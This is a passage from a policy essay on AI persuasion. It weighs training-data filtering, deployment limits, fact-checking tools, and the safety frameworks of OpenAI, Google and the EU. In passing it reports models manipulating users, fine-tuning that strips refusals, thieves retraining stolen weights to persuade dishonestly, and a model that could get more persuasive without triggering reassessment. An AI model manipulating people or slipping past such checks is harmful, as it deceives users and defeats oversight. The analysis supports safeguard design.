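The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the search flagged. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

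The researchers then asked the models harmless questions used as a proxy for testing dangerous knowledge. In one format, the filtered models did no better than guessing. Their general knowledge, reading comprehension and common sense barely declined.

The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. Attackers can usually undo post-training safeguards with a few hundred steps of further training, each a small adjustment to the model. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant biology.

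The method has limits. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, they used it well, so a search tool could supply much of what they lacked. The models were also small, and weaker than others of their size.

O'Brien and colleagues also explain why filtering training data may not work for every hazard. Other groups had filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text, and their models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents. Being rude or going along with a harmful request takes no precise knowledge, so these tendencies can emerge from almost any text. Manipulation seems similar, since inventing a deadline for a clinic takes no specialist knowledge.

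Even in biology, the boundary was rough. In the last stage of training, the list of terms alone removed 9.36% of documents. Adding the classifier cut this to 4.96%, so the classifier judged nearly half of the flagged documents harmless.

### What the same attempt would cost with persuasion

A filter for persuasion would have trouble identifying persuasive text, because persuasion has no technical vocabulary. A list containing "because", "surely" and "imagine" would flag most books. A classifier would have to judge each writer's purpose instead, and it would flag sermons and advertisements, but also court judgments, book reviews, job applications, and every scientific paper that argues for its conclusion.

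If persuasion is general competence, a filter thorough enough to remove it would damage much else:

- **Teaching.** A pupil believes that heavy things fall faster, because a hammer beats a feather to the floor. A good teacher sees where the belief comes from and drops two sheets of paper, one flat and one crumpled. A model that could not change a mind in this way could state the right answer but not do much about the wrong one.
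- **Medical advice.** A patient with high blood pressure feels fine and wants to stop taking the tablets. The doctor has to make an invisible danger believable and deal with a worry about side effects. A model that could only list facts would be about as useful as the leaflet in the box.
- **Debate.** A student who has to defend homework needs to hear the best case for abolishing it. A model that argued feebly for both sides would send the student in unprepared.

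Filtering might weaken defenses as well. A model that had never read a fraudulent email would probably be poor at warning people about one. The groups that filtered harmful text similarly concluded that models sometimes have to understand bad behavior to resist it.

An attacker would also find persuasion much easier to restore than biology. Producing the biology documents and test questions cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues think the difficulty of getting good data could hold attackers back. But anyone can download speeches and advertisements for free.

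Someone who holds the distinct-skill view could propose a much narrower filter. If models learn the skill from seeing what works on people, the developer could keep persuasive writing and remove only the records that pair a message with its effect. Old advertisements would stay in the training data, but the filter would remove company tests that show which of two versions sold more, and the markers on r/ChangeMyView that identify replies that changed somebody's mind. Such records are fairly rare and easy to recognise, so removing them would be easy and lose little data. It is unknown whether a model trained without them would be any less persuasive, and a company could always collect new ones.

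### The remaining options

Developers and governments have at least four other options, and the case for each depends on which view is right.

| Option | If persuasion is a distinct skill | If persuasion is general competence |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid training models on belief change | Holds back much of the danger | Cheap, but delays little |
| Shape when and how models persuade | Worth doing | The main way to make a model safer |
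| Limit who uses models to persuade, and for what | Worth doing | Worth doing |
| Help listeners check claims | Worth finishing before the skill arrives | The main use left for differential development |

Training on belief change is hard to avoid. A company that rewards a model for sales, sign-ups or returning users is training it on people's reactions. Rewarding ordinary approval might have the same effect, since the four models that manipulated most in CogManip were among the five that the public rated highest. The UK AI Security Institute already restricts access to the transcripts from the British experiments, which is a version of avoiding such training. But if one company abstains and its rivals don't, the skill will be developed just as soon.

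If persuasion is general competence put to a purpose, the natural choice is to shape a model's propensities. But a little further training can remove refusals, and good behavior in one task is weak evidence of good behavior in the next. A developer would need to test for slant, pressure and deception separately in sales, politics and medical advice, and repeat the tests after each round of training.

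Limits on deployment work whether persuasion is a separate capability or part of general competence, because they reduce the number of people a persuader reaches. A company that stops a campaign from texting 100,000 voters through its chatbot prevents the same harm in either case. But the limits also stop honest campaigns, including small ones that can't afford canvassers.

Helping listeners comes closest to what Bostrom proposed, and it can begin before the dispute is settled. In the contest with human experts, the AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation. If a listener needed two minutes to check each one, checking a 15-minute conversation would take 74 minutes, which few people would do. Software could do it in seconds. The AI fact-checker in the British experiments agreed closely with professionals, so the main thing still needed is a product that checks claims while people are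 talking.

If persuasion is general competence, each improvement in the persuader should also improve the checker, since both rely on knowledge and careful reading. This is mildly reassuring, but the persuader improves automatically, whereas somebody has to build the checker and listeners have to use it. A checker would also miss an argument made entirely of true but carefully chosen facts, and it couldn't settle questions of value.

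### Persuasion in OpenAI's rules

OpenAI used to test new models for persuasion under the same framework as it used for biological weapons and hacking. It stopped doing so in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April. The company now tracks a capability only if the risk from it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself met these criteria. OpenAI decided to handle persuasion in three other ways:

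- through its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave;
- by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying;
- by investigating misuse, including covert influence operations.

In a fuller explanation quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, OpenAI argued that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions from society as a whole, and that the risks do not fit its definition of severe harm. It gave its work on content provenance, or labelling material with its origin, as an example of such a solution. A voter could learn from a provenance label that a video came from an AI, but not whether the video's claims are true. The labels also add little for someone who already knows they are talking to a chatbot.

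OpenAI did not argue that persuasion is just general competence, but someone who held that view would probably also recommend handling persuasion through rules on behavior and use.

Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, objected that OpenAI had dropped persuasion even from its list of capabilities to research. OpenAI's earlier framework had defined a "critical" level, at which a model could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Mowshowitz doubts that society could cope with such a model, and thinks companies need to track a risk long before it becomes a problem.

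Part of the criticism concerns the rule that a harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Mowshowitz sees some sense in the rule, since people can often deal with a slow harm once it starts. But a harm from persuasion may be remediable only while people still want to remedy it. If a chatbot has convinced a widow that a fraudulent fund is a good investment, she won't call her bank, and she may defend the chatbot to her children. A very persuasive model could also lead people to underestimate how persuasive it is.

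The evidence so far mostly supports OpenAI's position. In the contest with human experts, the AI's effect on opinions mostly faded within ten months, and corrections made soon afterward reversed the effect of conspiracy arguments. But people who have already sent money don't get it back when the effect fades, and Mowshowitz was writing about much stronger models than the ones in these studies.

Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported other reactions in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. An AI safety researcher who asked not to be named thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before a model is released. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, said the decision ignored context, since persuasion could be especially dangerous for children or for people in authoritarian states.

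How much protection OpenAI lost by dropping the persuasion category depends partly on whether persuasion is a separate capability. If persuasion rises with general capability, a model that could talk almost anyone into anything would probably reach OpenAI's thresholds for biology or hacking first, which would alert the company to the danger. If persuasion is a separate skill, it could improve sharply without the model reaching any of the remaining thresholds. Even if it does rise with general capability, those thresholds would trigger the wrong safeguards, since blocking questions about viruses does not stop a model from pressing a pensioner to change funds.

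### Google's threshold and the European code

Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation that September, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably result. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

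The definition describes efficacy more than skill, since it depends on what happens to people who talk to the model. Google also measures propensity. When Google DeepMind (2026) presented the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, it said measuring both efficacy and propensity improves understanding of how AI manipulation works and helps in designing safeguards against it.

Google treats harmful manipulation as a form of misuse, in which someone uses the model to manipulate others. To judge whether the remaining misuse risk is acceptable, it considers how often the model refuses and how well its safeguards resist attempts to bypass them. It lists the model's own propensities separately, under risks from misaligned models and from AI that speeds up AI research. Both parts of the framework could therefore miss a model that slants its advice without being asked to.

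Google also assumes some link between general capability and particular dangers. After assessing a model, it fully reassesses a later version only if that version is materially more capable in a way that could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk. To judge this, it looks at such things as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks, and it may run shorter versions of its danger tests. If persuasion is general competence, this is a sensible way to save effort. But if it is a distinct skill, a version trained on people's reactions might become more persuasive without scoring higher on general benchmarks, and so avoid a full reassessment unless Google also ran the shorter manipulation test.

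The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI combines the two approaches. It names harmful manipulation as a systemic risk and lists models' propensities, as well as their capabilities, among the possible sources of such risks. Goldman and Kahn reported in April 2025 that some members of the European Parliament were worried about an earlier draft, which had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary.

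The code therefore doesn't require anyone to decide whether persuasion is a separate capability. That seems wise while the evidence is unsettled, but it leaves companies to work out which measurement should count for more when the two conflict. For example, a model that is skilled at manipulation but almost never attempts it needs different safeguards from one that manipulates often but clumsily.

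### The October 2026 Model Spec

OpenAI relies on its Model Spec to control persuasion, so the wording matters. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) promised not to allow the use of its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. It reorganised the document a year later. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found the red lines unchanged, including the one on manipulation.

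Two of the new version's provisions bear directly on unprompted persuasion. The first, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), is that models should approach questions objectively unless a user or developer explicitly asks for a particular perspective. They should not adopt a perspective just because they guess the user would like to hear it. A model asked about tax plans should therefore compare them, and argue for one only if asked to.

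The second provision covers users who may be about to make a mistake. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI gives the example of someone who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may point out considerations and help the user reflect, but it must not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision. This allows some unprompted persuasion, provided it is rational and leaves the choice to the user.

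Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. This matters for persuasion, where hard cases are common. For example, if a user drafting a resignation letter asks only for help with spelling, it is not obvious whether warning them once about resigning is care and warning them three times is pressure.

The rules also help only if models follow them, and Newsroom America reports that OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025), a study by outside researchers, tested 16 models from an earlier generation against their developers' published rules. GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average but lower on avoiding political manipulation. It did better at presenting varied political opinions, so presenting several opinions on request and not pushing one are evidently different habits. OpenAI has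 since built its own tests of how well models follow the Model Spec, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*.

### Stolen weights and the worst case

The main objection to relying on a model's propensities is that anyone who holds its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can change those propensities. A company may train its model to persuade honestly and only when asked, but a thief could retrain it to persuade dishonestly and without being asked. Google protects the weights of dangerous models because someone who obtains or alters them may be able to remove every safeguard. On this argument, capability determines how much harm a model could do in the worst case, so evaluators should worry about capability first.

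The objection is right about measurement. A developer who tests only how often a model persuades will not know what a thief could do with it, so evaluators need to measure persuasive skill with refusals excluded, even if that skill is just general competence. Filtering the training data would answer the objection better than any other safeguard, because a thief cannot use knowledge that the model never learned. But filtering out persuasion would remove much of what makes the model useful.

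The two views call for different policies on protecting model weights. If persuasion is a distinct skill, a model with extra persuasion training deserves extra protection. If it is general competence, developers should protect all their most capable models, and a persuasion test will seldom change the decision. Google's framework currently fits the second policy. It recommends the same security level for harmful manipulation as for its hacking and biological weapons thresholds, and reserves higher levels for AI that speeds up or automates AI research. Google says it does not recommend a higher level for manipulation because the harm would unfold more slowly and society can defend itself.

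Protecting models from theft also gains less time than one might hope. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the best models with freely available weights lag the best closed models by only six to twelve months. On the earlier assumptions, with computing power growing fourfold a year and each tenfold increase adding 1.6 points, a stolen model would be only about half a point to one point more persuasive than the best free one. This counts only gains from scale, and two versions of GPT-4o that apparently had equal scale differed by more than 3 points. Still, the calculation suggests that the worst case depends heavily on freely available models. When Google assesses the risk of releasing a model, it considers whether a similar model with weaker safeguards is already public.

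A thief would also lack an audience. Removing a model's refusals doesn't get voters to talk to it, and few voters answered the campaign chatbots that Tadepalli described. Fraudsters need fewer replies than campaigns do, because a few victims can make a fraud profitable, so weak safeguards probably matter more for fraud than for elections.

A company that runs a popular chatbot has both the model's weights and a large audience, and it can change the model's behavior by adding a sentence to its instructions. Google says that background checks and access restrictions are enough to deal with misuse by insiders, but those measures would not stop the company itself from deciding to misuse the model. Kalla's covert chatbot had almost no effect in eight weeks, which is somewhat reassuring, though a company could also slant the answers to questions that users ask directly. Capability tests would not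 reveal such slant, but outsiders could look for it by testing the public chatbot, as evaluators could with the two pension plans.
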